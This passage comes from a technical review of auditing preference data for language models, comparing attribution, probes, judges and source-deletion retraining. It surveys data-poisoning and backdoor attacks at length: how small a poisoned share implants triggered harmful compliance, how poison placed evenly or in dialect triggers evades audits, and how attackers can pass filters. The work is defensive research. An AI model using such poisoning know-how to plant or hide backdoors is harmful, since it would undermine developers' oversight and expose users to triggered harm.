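
Many of the other top-ranked sentences were relevant. "The boy hurt his knee", for instance, could help a model learn that "boy" goes with "himself". For facts, though, 66% of the top-ranked Wikipedia sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, and 19% mentioned both. A simple keyword search did worse than influence functions on facts, but it found the reflexives perfectly.

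K-FAC, a close relative of EK-FAC, was the most consistent method, and gradient similarity was the weakest. For reflexives and words such as "anymore", influence on the correct sentence was not enough without the contrast with the incorrect one. This supports targeting the gap between refusing and complying instead of the probability of a refusal alone.

The study also found that scaling all gradients to the same length, as cosine scores do, gave extra weight to single words in very short sentences. About 22% of the top-ranked sentences for facts were fragments such as a place and a date. Refusals are often short, so an auditor should check whether responses get high cosine scores just because they are short.

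These were small GPT-2 models with one seed each, and the researchers chose properties that plausibly depend on specific sentences. Even so, the models retained most facts after the researchers removed the sentences that stated them. Broad behaviours such as sycophancy are probably harder to trace.

### Concentrated signals and known targets

Attribution has done best on planted data, but filtering has also worked on some natural data and failed on some planted data.

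| Behaviour | Origin | Where the signal was | Effect of removing top-ranked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, DABUF | planted | 0.2% of the data | large on XSTest-Response, mixed on ToxicChat |
| Misalignment from risky finance | planted | half of the data | large with a judge or probe, small with EK-FAC |
| Misalignment from career advice | planted | all of the data | small |
| Refusal, Olmo 3 SFT | natural | absent from coding data | clear |
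| Harmful compliance, OLMo 2 DPO | natural | largely in 8% of pairs | large |
| Sycophantic agreement, Olmo 3 DPO | natural | apparently spread over half of the pairs | small |

It matters more whether the examples left after filtering can still teach the behaviour. If a dataset contains $n$ bad examples and $m$ of them are enough for the full effect, a filter has to find more than a fraction $1-m/n$ of them before the behaviour begins to weaken. For the career advice, 5% was enough, so a filter would have to find more than 95%. Harmless data can make the filter's task easier by diluting the remaining bad examples, which may be why the probe did so well in the finance test even with 1,417 of them left.

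All of these methods also require the auditor to specify a target. The target can be imperfect, as Paulo and colleagues got similar results when they used only half of their test questions to calculate influence. But it has to resemble the training data, as the HelpSteer2 result shows, and someone has to have noticed the behaviour first. To find unnoticed behaviours, an auditor has to start with a method that needs no target, such as Bhalla and colleagues' comparison of chosen and rejected responses across groups of pairs.

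## Which methods detect poisoned preference data?

An accidental bias usually comes from how a source was made, so it tends to affect most of that source. An attacker can choose which pairs to corrupt, where to put them and when the resulting behaviour appears, which makes poisoned data harder to trace to a source.

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of attack on preference data. Attackers can reverse the labels of existing pairs, as a malicious annotator might, or insert new pairs, for instance by contributing to an open dataset. Either kind can include a trigger, which is a phrase, topic or style in the prompt that activates the bad behaviour. A model with such a hidden behaviour has a backdoor and usually behaves normally when the trigger is absent.

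### How much poison is enough?

The earliest measurements are now mainly of historical interest because they used models from 2024 or earlier. *RLHFPoison* (2023) reversed labels, and *Best-of-Venom* (2024) inserted pairs. In *PoisonBench* (2024), Fu, Sharma and colleagues then compared 22 models. In one test, they rewrote 3% of the chosen responses in HH to mention a brand or a political topic and added a trigger to the corresponding prompts. After DPO, the trigger raised the rate of such mentions by 0.7 to 82 percentage points, depending on the model.

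They also varied the poisoned share $r$ from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the mention rate $f$ rose roughly in a straight line. For one brand and Llama 3 8B, the fit was

$$\ln f = -7.41 + 143.37\,r.$$

Each additional percentage point of poison therefore multiplies the rate by about 4. Under Fu and colleagues' formula, 0.1% poison would raise the rate only from 0.06% to 0.07%, which contradicts their conclusion that even minimal poisoning can change behaviour substantially. The formula also fails at higher shares, since it predicts that Qwen 1.5 14B would mention the brand in 140% of its responses with 5% poison.

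The share of poisoned data is a poor guide to its effect. With the same brand and 3% poison, the increase on Llama 3 8B was 5 points with one trigger and 97 with another. The choice of pairs matters too. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) reversed some of the labels in a set of about 102,000 safety-related pairs and trained reward models on the data. Reversing a random 5% left a small model's safety score at 92.8, compared with 92.3 for clean data. Reversing the 0.5% of pairs that most strongly rewarded safe behaviour lowered it to 83.1.

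In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned both the SFT and the preference data. The table shows how often a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model complied with harmful requests that contained the trigger.

| Poisoned SFT refusals | Reversed DPO pairs | Compliance with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| up to 4% | none | 0% |
| none | 1.5% | 92.8% |
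| none | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Clean DPO seemed to remove the SFT poison, but the poison still made a later attack on the preference data more effective. Sanderson and colleagues call this the single-attacker illusion, because each attack looks harmless when tested alone. The term fits reinforcement learning with a reward model better than DPO, because reversing 5% of the reward model's pairs did almost nothing by itself, whereas reversing 1.5% of the DPO pairs was enough for a strong attack. The SFT percentages are shares of 4,500 refusal examples, so 0.5% is about 22 examples.

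The relative importance of the share and the number of poisoned examples may depend on whether the attack uses a trigger. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) analysed a simplified version of DPO, in which the model is linear in fixed features, in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*. To steer training to a chosen target, an attacker must reverse enough labels to cancel the total gradient $g^\dagger$ that the clean data produce at that target, which takes at least $\lVert g^\dagger\rVert/(2\beta)$ reversals. Doubling the clean data roughly doubles this gradient, so the attacker needs about the same share as before. But clean pairs rarely contain a trigger and may do little to counteract a triggered behaviour, so the number of poisoned pairs could matter more in that case.

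The experiments fit this explanation but do not test it directly. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that, without a trigger, 2,000 poisoned SFT examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Earlier work they cite found that backdoor success depended instead on the number of poisoned examples.

### Filters based on loss or reward margins

A simple defence is to remove pairs that appear mislabelled because a model has a high loss on them or gives the rejected response the higher reward. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) tested such filters on poisoned preference pairs for image generators. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean pairs, a filter on the reward margin caught 4.5% of the poisoned ones, slightly fewer than random selection would. The best detector measured how unusual the chosen image's features were and caught 23.8%. If 1% of 100,000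 pairs were poisoned, it would flag 238 of them along with 4,950 clean pairs, so under 5% of the flagged pairs would be poisoned.

Data from *PoisonBench* suggest why margin filters fail on text as well. A separate reward model gave responses rewritten to mention one brand an average score of 59.5, compared with 60.6 for the originals and 55.3 for the rejected responses. The poisoned response is therefore usually better than the rejected one, as its label indicates. In another attack, Fu and colleagues reversed the labels on pairs whose responses were almost equally good overall, so a margin filter has little to detect.

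A second problem arises if the model that checks the labels was trained on them. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), models trained with DPO on data with 10% poisoned pairs learned the poisoned preferences. The loss on these pairs is then low, so they look like good data.

Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, measured this problem on images by comparing each image's label with those of the most similar images. When they used the poisoned model to measure similarity, the AUC for finding dogs mislabelled as cats was 0.55, barely above chance. With features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels, it was 0.97. But a high AUC did not guarantee a safe model. A competing detector had the higher AUC on two of the four pairs of classes they tested, yet on dogs and cats it left 2.6 times as much of the attack in place after retraining.

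For preference data, the equivalent is a reward model that has not trained on the mixture. Flagging the labels it disagrees with would still not be enough to identify individual poisoned pairs. In the open DPO datasets described earlier, a separate reward model disagreed with 20–30% of the labels. If 1% of the labels were reversed and the model also disagreed with all of those, only about 4% of the flagged pairs would be poisoned.

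### Tracing a bad response to its training data

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, start from a bad response and search for the SFT examples behind it. Their method, representation gradient tracing (RepT), describes each example with two vectors from one layer of the model. The first is the model's activation at the last token of the prompt, $H_{\text{last}}$. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at the first token of the response, $g_{\text{first}}$. The score of a training example is the cosine similarity between its combined vector and that of the bad response:

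$$\text{score}(i)=\cos\big([H_{\text{last}},g_{\text{first}}]_i,\ [H_{\text{last}},g_{\text{first}}]_{\text{bad}}\big).$$

They tested it on about 5,000 instruction examples, 5% of which were openly harmful or contained a backdoor. The table shows what percentage of the 100 highest-ranked examples were poisoned. Random selection would give 5%.

| Method | Harmful, Llama 2 7B | Harmful, Llama 3 8B | Backdoor, Llama 2 7B | Backdoor, Llama 3 8B |
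|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 5.6% | 22.5% | 5.3% | 3.1% |
| DataInf | 0.3% | 13.3% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| LESS | 42.5% | 45.3% | 8.5% | 4.9% |
| RepT | 99.6% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |

RepT was also fast, taking 22 minutes on Llama 2 7B compared with 20 hours for influence functions. But the backdoor test is easier than it looks, because the search started from responses to prompts that began with the trigger, a fixed piece of text. Someone who recognises the trigger in such a prompt can find the same examples with an ordinary text search. RepT would be more useful for triggers without fixed wording, which this test did not include.

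Min and colleagues got better results using influence functions on biased preference labels, perhaps because they measured influence on a whole validation set instead of a single bad response. Li and colleagues also point out that short responses tend to have larger gradients, which distorts some of the scores.

RepT would need some adjustment to work on preference data. Both responses in a pair follow the same prompt, so $H_{\text{last}}$ is identical for both, and only the gradient part can show whether someone has swapped the labels.

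### Features inside a reward model

Shi and colleagues score preference pairs directly. They trained a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Bhalla and colleagues used on Dolci, on the activations of a reward model. From its 16,384 features they kept 32 that differed strongly between chosen and rejected responses and that GPT-4o rated as clearly related to safety. If $\Phi(y)$ is the total activation of the safe features on response $y$ minus that of the unsafe ones, and $|y|$ is the response's length in tokens, a pair's score is

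$$s=\frac{\Phi(y_c)}{|y_c|}-\frac{\Phi(y_r)}{|y_r|}.$$

A high score means the label rewards safe behaviour. Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest scores raised the safety score of the smaller reward model to 94.2, compared with 93.0 after random removal. For the larger model, the scores were 96.5 and 94.3. These gains are modest, since each score has a standard error of nearly one point and 4% was the best of five removal rates.

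The study planted poison but did not measure how much of it the scores could find, or with what precision. Based on the formula, the scores should do well against the study's own attack. Shi and colleagues swapped the labels of the highest-scoring pairs, which reverses the sign of $s$, so those pairs would then have the lowest scores. This works only if the features keep their meaning after the reward model has trained on poisoned data. The scores would also miss poison unrelated to safety, such as hidden advertising.

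### Three ways to place the poison

Whether an audit of sources can find poison depends on where the attacker puts it. Suppose ten sources supply 100,000 preference pairs, and 2,000 of those pairs contain a trigger and have reversed labels. Assume, as in Sanderson and colleagues' experiment, that 2% poison makes the model comply with every triggered request, while clean data bring compliance close to zero.

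An auditor could retrain the model without each source in turn, or compare the sources' average attribution scores. For the second method, we assume that a poisoned pair scores one standard deviation higher than an ordinary pair, and that the averages of ordinary sources have a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Where the poison is | Compliance after removing the affected source, tested with the trigger | Change when tested without the trigger | Studentized deleted residual of its average score |
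|---|---|---|---|
| All of one source with 2,000 pairs | about 0% | none | 9.3 |
| 5% of one source with 40,000 pairs | about 0% | none | 0.5 |
| 2% of every source | 100% | none | 0 |

The wholly bad source is easy to find by either method, provided that the retrained models are tested with the trigger.

When the bad pairs are in an otherwise good source, the 38,000 good pairs dilute them. The source's average score rises by only 0.05 standard deviations, well within the ordinary differences between sources. Retraining without the source can still reveal a triggered effect, because it removes all the poison, but it doesn't distinguish the bad pairs from the good ones. If the poison has no trigger, the good pairs can cancel its effect, so retraining can miss it.

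Dividing the data into smaller sources can help here. If a single annotator supplied the 2,000 bad pairs, dividing by annotator groups them into a source that contains only bad pairs. This requires a record of who labelled each pair, which many open datasets lack.

If the poison is spread evenly, no source stands out. Deleting one source leaves the poisoned share at 2%, because every other source has the same share. Replacing it with clean data lowers the share only to 1.8%, and Sanderson and colleagues' attack worked 93% of the time at 1.5%. The remedies for masking, deleting groups of sources or running a forward search, would not help either, because every source is equally poisoned and there is no clean core to start from. *PoisonBench* scattered its poison at random through a dataset, so an auditor who divided that dataset into random parts would face this problem.

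The auditor would need to group the pairs by something other than origin. Bhalla and colleagues group pairs with similar content, which might put the poisoned pairs together if the trigger is a topic or a distinctive style.

### Why triggers hide the effect

All three cases look normal without the trigger. If a share $q$ of the test prompts contains it, the measured source effect is

$$(1-q)\,e_{\text{without}}+q\,e_{\text{with}},$$

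where $e_{\text{without}}$ and $e_{\text{with}}$ are the effects on prompts without and with the trigger. If the poison raises compliance by 100 points with the trigger and by nothing without it, and one prompt in 10,000 contains it, the measured effect is 0.01 points. Seed noise is much larger than that.

The poisoned models in *PoisonBench* generally stayed within 2% of clean models when the trigger was absent, and those in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* even improved on the ordinary benchmark.

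The trigger can also be a dialect that many ordinary users write in, rather than a strange string that only an attacker would type. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) poisoned SFT data by pairing prompts in African American Vernacular English with toxic responses. When 1% of the data was poisoned, a small Llama model became markedly more toxic towards users of that dialect, while its responses to standard English changed comparatively little. An audit that tests only standard English could therefore miss this harm.

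Influence functions have the same blind spot because they estimate the effect of training data on a chosen target, and a target without the trigger measures the model's normal behaviour. Including the trigger solves this in principle, but the backdoor results above show that the scores can still be no better than chance.

Scoring the pairs before training may work better for some attacks. The SFT checkpoint has not yet learned the trigger, so it should score a poisoned pair that rewards compliance with a harmful request like any other such pair. Bhalla and colleagues' refusal filter could then catch the pair without anyone knowing the trigger, but it would miss a poisoned pair whose chosen response looks harmless.

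An approximate guess at the trigger can also be enough to expose it. When Fu and colleagues used the years 2024 and 2025 as triggers, the helpfulness score of Llama 3 8B fell from about 63 to 27. The score was also low for 2026 and 2027, at 28 and 32, though neither year was in the training data. Varying the dates, languages, dialects and topics in test prompts therefore gives the auditor some chance of finding a trigger of this kind. A candidate trigger is easy to confirm in a reward model. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) compares the scores of the same two responses with and without the trigger and checks whether the preference reverses.

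### Checks on the data themselves

Some checks on preference data do not depend on the measured result. The simplest is to count words. Before poisoning, one of the brands in *PoisonBench* appeared in 56 of HH's 160,800 chosen responses and in 53 of the rejected ones. Poisoning 3% of the pairs adds about 4,800 mentions to the chosen responses, an increase that is conspicuous even though each rewritten response may look natural.

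To find reversed labels, the auditor could look for phrases that are unusually common in prompts with suspicious labels. Suppose an independent reward model disagrees with 25% of all labels but with 75% of the labels on prompts that contain a certain phrase. About 30 preference pairs with that phrase would be enough to make the difference statistically significant, even after correcting for testing a million phrases. This method in effect treats each phrase as a source, so it would miss a trigger that has no fixed wording.

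Attackers who know which checks a developer uses can design data to pass them, and could in principle also shift attribution scores onto clean examples. In Draganov and colleagues' experiments, the poisoned SFT responses slightly favoured a person, country or religion without naming it. Filters flagged less than 6% of these responses, about the same rate as for clean data, even when the filter was a language model given details of how the attack worked. Paraphrasing every response with another model did not reliably stop the attack either.

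Poisoning might be easier to detect in averages over a source than in single examples. Draganov and colleagues trained a classifier to sort examples into clean data and four kinds of poison. It was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so it is of little use for filtering individual examples. But over 1,000 examples, a 10-point difference is about seven standard errors, which could be enough to recognise a poisoned source. However, this classifier was trained on the poison itself, which is an unrealistic advantage.

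### Limiting the damage without finding the poison

A developer who cannot find the poison can still try to limit its effect. In the simplified version of DPO, reversing a label shifts that pair's gradient by $\beta v_i$, where $v_i$ is the difference between the features of the two responses. The size of this shift, $s_i=\beta\lVert v_i\rVert$, is the same whichever response is marked as chosen, so an attacker cannot change it by reversing the label. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes removing the $K$ pairs with the largest $s_i$, where $K$ is the largest number of reversed labels the developer expects.

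Removal also discards good pairs. Without a defence, $K$ reversals among $N$ pairs can shift the average gradient by at most the sum of the $K$ largest $s_i$, divided by $N$. The paper's explicit bound for the defended model includes the same sum, to account for possible bias from discarding good pairs, plus further terms. The defended model's worst-case guarantee is therefore weaker than the limit that applies without a defence. The actual bias can be much smaller if the discarded pairs resemble the rest. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, removal helped most when the reversed labels were concentrated among the pairs with the largest $s_i$.

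## Which method should an auditor use, and in what order?

An auditor should first retrain the model with whole sources removed to measure their effects, then use the meta-analytic diagnostics to judge whether the largest effect is unusual. Influence functions, probes and LLM judges are most useful for finding the responsible preference pairs within a source that retraining has already linked to the behavior.

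| | Meta-analytic diagnostics | Influence functions | Activation probes | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit scored | source | pair | pair | pair |
| Access needed | source effects, usually from retraining | data, weights and gradients | data and activations, often from both the SFT and the tuned model | data only |
| Must the auditor name the behaviour first? | yes | yes | usually | yes |
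| Cost for about 378,000 pairs | seconds, plus the training runs | 128 GPU-hours or more | 12 GPU-hours, plus building the probe | about $500 |
| Redundant data | missed unless the auditor deletes groups | the sum over a source is too small | copies get equal scores, which don't show how many have to go | same as for probes |
| Meaning of a flag | the source's effect is unlike the others' | a small change in the pair's weight should change the behaviour | the pair pushes activations in the direction of the behaviour | the text looks like the behaviour |

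The compute figures come from Goodfire's work on OLMo 2, and the 128 GPU-hours are for LESS, which leaves out curvature. EK-FAC probably takes more. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee needed two hours on eight GPUs for 25,000 examples. If compute grows in proportion to the number of examples, 378,000 would take about 240 GPU-hours.

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, advise scoring the unit one intends to change. In an experiment they cite on a small language model, removing the 10% of pretraining documents with the highest influence cut toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents cut it by 33% but made the model much worse at predicting text. The document scores had mixed up toxic passages with common words and isolated odd tokens. Penalising only dense clusters of high-scoring tokens,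 about 2% of the text, cut toxicity four- to tenfold. For sycophancy in Olmo 3, the right unit was larger than a preference pair, since filtering pairs failed and comparing recipes worked.

### The audit step by step

1. Record where each pair came from: the prompt dataset, the two response models, the judge and its instructions, and the method of making pairs.
2. Before measuring anything, fix the behaviours, the test prompts, the definition of a source and the cut-offs. Write down what each source is for, and how much capability or extra over-refusal a repair may cost.
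3. Screen the sources without retraining. Test the response models for the behaviour, average probe or judge scores over each source, and look for shared prompts.
4. Retrain without each source, with several seeds, and measure the source effects.
5. Calculate the heterogeneity and the studentized deleted residuals. Also compare the sum of the source effects with the total change since the SFT checkpoint.
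6. Delete groups of sources that share prompts, response models or a judge.
7. Use attribution to rank the pairs inside the sources or groups that stand out.
8. Retrain without the top-ranked pairs, using new seeds and new test prompts. Compare the result with removing equally many random pairs from the same source.
9. Test the repaired model for lost capability and over-refusal.

An auditor should use the screen in step 3 to decide which sources to test first, but not to clear any of them. Similarity to the test prompts is an especially poor guide. When Siboni and Rostami selected sources by their similarity to a target task, they included the most harmful source in four of eight cases, because a similarity score doesn't show whether a source helps or harms.

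An auditor who chooses the behaviours in advance may also miss one that nobody thought of. Goodfire found almost no overall change in sycophancy after DPO on Dolci, but the tuned model had started to praise users for nonsensical physics theories. Goodfire discovered this by comparing chosen and rejected responses across groups of pairs. It also matched random test prompts to training pairs with similar activation changes, and found clusters of harmful compliance without naming a target behaviour first. A behaviour found this way needs its own test on fresh prompts before it counts as a result.

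The retraining in step 4 should follow the developer's own recipe. *Watch and Learn* (2026) measured each source's contribution to a model trained on images and text under three training strategies, and found that the value of diverse sources depended on the strategy.

Step 7 needs a trial run on planted data, like Rosser and Lee's test with risky financial advice. If a method misses the planted data, a negative result on the real mixture means little. Finding the planted data is weaker evidence that the method will work on the real mixture, because planted data are usually easier to find.

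The last step, checking for side effects, is easy to neglect. The mixtures Siboni and Rostami selected usually improved the target task but averaged 2.4 points lower on the other tasks than an equal mixture of all sources. Goodfire's repairs also slightly raised over-refusal. Matlin and colleagues recommend setting limits for side effects beforehand, so that a gain on one measure isn't used to justify an unacceptable loss on another.

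### How many training runs?

With 20 sources and three seeds, training on the full mixture and on each mixture with one source deleted takes $21\times3=63$ runs. Deleting each of the $\binom{20}{2}=190$ pairs of sources takes another 570. If one run takes 50 GPU-hours at $2.50 per hour, the 63 runs cost about $7,900 and the 570 pair runs about $71,000.

| Design | Runs | What the auditor loses |
|---|---|---|
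| Single deletions | 63 | effects of redundant sources |
| Single deletions and all pairs | 633 | redundancy among three or more sources |
| Delete five groups of four, then the four members of one flagged group | 30 | opposite effects that cancel within a group |
| Random subsets, each with about half of the sources | 63 | the effect in the actual mixture, and most interactions |

Deleting groups first seems the best choice for a small budget, particularly if the auditor forms the groups by response model or recipe, because a group deletion then also tests for the most likely kind of redundancy. Each additional flagged group adds 12 runs.

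Random subsets make better use of the same number of runs, because every run contributes to the estimates for all 20 sources. If the effects simply add up and seed noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, a source effect estimated from 63 random subsets has a standard error of about $0.3\sigma$, compared with $0.8\sigma$ for single deletions. Two redundant sources are also both absent from about a quarter of the subsets, so the estimate for each includes some of their shared effect. But the estimates describe an average over mixtures half the size of the real one. A regression with all pairwise interactions has 211 coefficients, too many to estimate from 63 runs, but the auditor could test a few pairs named in advance.

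Siboni and Rostami had seven candidate sources for each task, and 24 random runs were nearly enough. At the same ratio, 20 sources would take about 70 runs.

In the same study, 24 runs took 22 GPU-hours on a 32-billion-parameter model and 11 to 16 on models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, so using a smaller model saved at most half the compute. The source effects were similar across sizes, but a check for degenerate output flagged most of the smallest model's runs. It seems reasonable to rank sources on a smaller model and confirm the important ones on the real model. Ranking individual pairs requires the real model from the start, because such rankings transferred badly between models in the emergent misalignment experiments.

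Developers also use shorter runs. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes tests of mid-training data that briefly train a smaller model on half established data and half one new source. This makes a bad source easy to notice. But if the source will supply 1% of the final mixture, the test uses 50 times its real share and may exaggerate its effect.

If the auditor has compute for a few extra runs, they should use it on the full mixture, because every comparison includes it. Raising its seeds from 3 to 12 takes nine more runs and reduces the seed-noise variance of each of the 20 source effects by more than a third.

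### One source raises harmful compliance

Suppose removing source 7 lowers the harmful-response rate by 8 points. The other 19 source effects average 0.2 points and differ no more than chance would explain. With three seeds and the test set from the earlier section on standard errors, each effect has a standard error of 1.1 points. The residual is

$$t_7=\frac{8-0.2}{\sqrt{1.1^2+1.1^2/19}}\approx 6.9.$$

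After a Bonferroni correction for 20 sources and three behaviours, the cut-off is about 4.0, so source 7 clearly stands out. In an audit of six sources, the same effect would have had a residual of about 6.5 and just missed the cut-off of 6.6.

The auditor now ranks the pairs inside source 7. A judge or a probe is sensible here because pairs that reward harmful compliance are usually recognisable. If removing the top-ranked tenth of the source lowers the rate by 7 points and removing a random tenth lowers it by 1, the developer can keep the other nine tenths. If both lower it by 1 point, the signal is probably spread through the source or the ranking is poor. The developer could then drop the source or generate new responses to its prompts, and would have to repeat the tests either way.

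### A diffuse source raises sycophancy

If 20 prompt datasets each supplied 6,250 delta-learning pairs, for a total of 125,000, removing one dataset would leave 118,750. That is far more than the 75,000 that were enough for Blank and colleagues, so all 20 source effects would be close to zero, with no large residual.

DPO raised the rate by 19 points, but the 20 effects summed in step 5 add up to almost nothing. If the sources acted independently, the effects would add up to 19. The comparison is noisy because any error in the full mixture's rate enters the sum 20 times. If seed noise is 0.6 points, as in the refusal experiment described earlier, the sum has a standard error of about 7 points with three seeds for the full mixture and under 4 with 12. With three seeds, an auditor can therefore only suspect that some sources are redundant or that their effects depend on each other, but with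 the nine extra runs the auditor can be fairly confident of it.

The auditor then regroups the same pairs by recipe and deletes each recipe in turn, which takes six runs with three seeds. Based on the run on judged pairs alone, removing the delta-learning pairs should lower the rate by about 10 points. A screen that needs little compute might have identified these pairs earlier, since the model that wrote the chosen responses gave in to objections far more often than the one that wrote the rejected responses.

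Ranking pairs inside the delta-learning group would probably waste money here. Blank and colleagues instead suggest changing how developers make the pairs. The chosen and rejected responses could come from models with similar rates of sycophancy, or a judge could pick from a large pool of models. The second option would only reduce the problem, since Dolci's judged pairs also raised sycophancy. An auditor should also check how much of delta learning's capability gain remains after the change.

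### A safety dataset causes over-refusal

In a third invented mixture, one safety dataset has by far the largest effect on two behaviours.

| Training data | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 5% | 15% |
| Without the safety dataset | 25% | 4% |
| Without its pairs that reward refusing harmless requests | 6% | 7% |

The dataset dominates both behaviours and would be an outlier for both. Deleting it would fix most of the over-refusal but make the model answer five times as many harmful requests. The developer bought the dataset for the 20-point reduction in harmful compliance, and the auditor should have written down that expectation in step 2. A rule that automatically deletes outliers would remove the most effective safety data first.

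The auditor does better to ask which refusals the dataset rewards. Grouping pairs by prompt content, as Bhalla and colleagues did, can separate pairs that reward refusing unsafe requests from those that reward refusing ordinary requests for advice. The developer can then remove or relabel only the second kind.

Some evidence suggests that this can work. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) tuned a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on 443 safety-related pairs, using labels from either explicit rules or an LLM judge. The two sets of labels disagreed on 93 pairs. The model refused 40.5% of harmless but dangerous-looking prompts when tuned on the rule-based labels and 45.6% when tuned on the judge's. Refusal of toxic prompts hardly differed (85.0% and 84.8%). Rates varied by only about 0.4 points between the five seeds, so noise does not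 explain the 5-point gap.

However, the refusal detector checked only for typical refusal phrases at the start of a response, so a response it counted as compliance could still be unhelpful. The rule-based method had also determined which pairs were available, so the experiment doesn't show that rules generally label better than judges.

### Recording why a response won

The rule-based labels come with a record that an auditor can check. Llama 3.3 70B first assigns a topic to the prompt and answers nine yes-or-no questions about the prompt and response, such as whether the user asks for step-by-step instructions. Eight written rules turn these answers into one of five verdicts, ranked from best to worst: helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance. The response with the better verdict becomes the chosen one.

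For example, a user asks about the history of a chemical weapon, and one response explains it while the other refuses. If the user is recorded as not having asked for a method or steps, the explanation counts as helpful compliance and wins. Changing that one answer makes the explanation harmful compliance, and the refusal wins. The auditor can see which answer decided the label, correct it, and recalculate every label that depends on it without calling the language model again.

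The records reproduced all 465 labels in the main dataset, and a solver confirmed that no two rules can give conflicting verdicts on the same answers. The accuracy of the answers themselves is much less certain. On 200 prompts that six people had also labelled, the model agreed with the majority only 76% of the time about whether the user wanted steps. In all 43 errors, the model labelled the prompt as a request for steps and most people did not. On sensitive topics, this kind of error can reward over-refusal.

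The model also refused to classify eight of the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm, so their pairs got no label. A safety dataset built this way could therefore lack some of the most important cases. An auditor should check the existing labels and count the missing ones by topic.

Most preference datasets record much less. Blank and colleagues could not calculate the average sycophancy of the models behind the Tulu 3 pairs because the dataset does not record which model wrote each response. With that column, they could have tested their explanation on a second mixture. For human labels, the record should include an anonymous annotator code and the time of each judgement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes an audit for biases that arise when the raters' own state shifts, which would be hard to carry out without this information.

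### Auditing without access to training

Ai2 says Goodfire needed the preference pairs, intermediate checkpoints, training recipes and evaluations to trace harmful compliance in Olmo. Of these, outside auditors of commercial models usually have at most some evaluations.

An auditor with access only to the finished model can measure refusals, harmful compliance and sycophancy but cannot attribute them to a data source. If another language model conducts the audit, the scores can also depend on the material it is given. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), with Grok as both auditor and target, the average harmful-compliance score was 6.5 when the auditor got no extra material and 3.8 when it got a real codebase. With DeepSeek as the target, the codebase made almost no difference. An auditor comparing two versions of a model should therefore give the automated auditor the same material both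 times.

An auditor who also has the model from before preference tuning can measure what that stage changed. Earlier checkpoints also help with choosing test questions. Huang and Cai looked for the questions on which the finished Tulu 3 70B model was most sensitive to pressure. Of the questions selected using its own DPO checkpoint, 90% were on the final list, compared with 50% of those selected using a related model trained from the same base. These questions help detect small changes but exaggerate the model's overall sycophancy, so the auditor also needs an unselected set. If the weights from before and after preference tuning are public, differences between the two models' activations can reveal roughly what the tuning data were about, at least when the data were narrow.

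If the data are public but the model is closed, the auditor can check the labels (as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did for human preferences), count overlaps and test the response models. These checks produce hypotheses about sources but don't measure their effects. Tuning an open model on the same data would measure the effect on that model, but the result may not carry over to the closed model, which may have started from a very different SFT checkpoint.

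For a closed model, it is probably best to have the developer do the retraining. The auditor would choose the source definitions, deletions and cut-offs in advance and keep the test prompts private, and the developer would supply answers from each retrained model. The data and weights would never leave the company. The auditor would still have to trust that the developer removed the right pairs, so it would help to plant a source whose effect the auditor knows and the developer does not.
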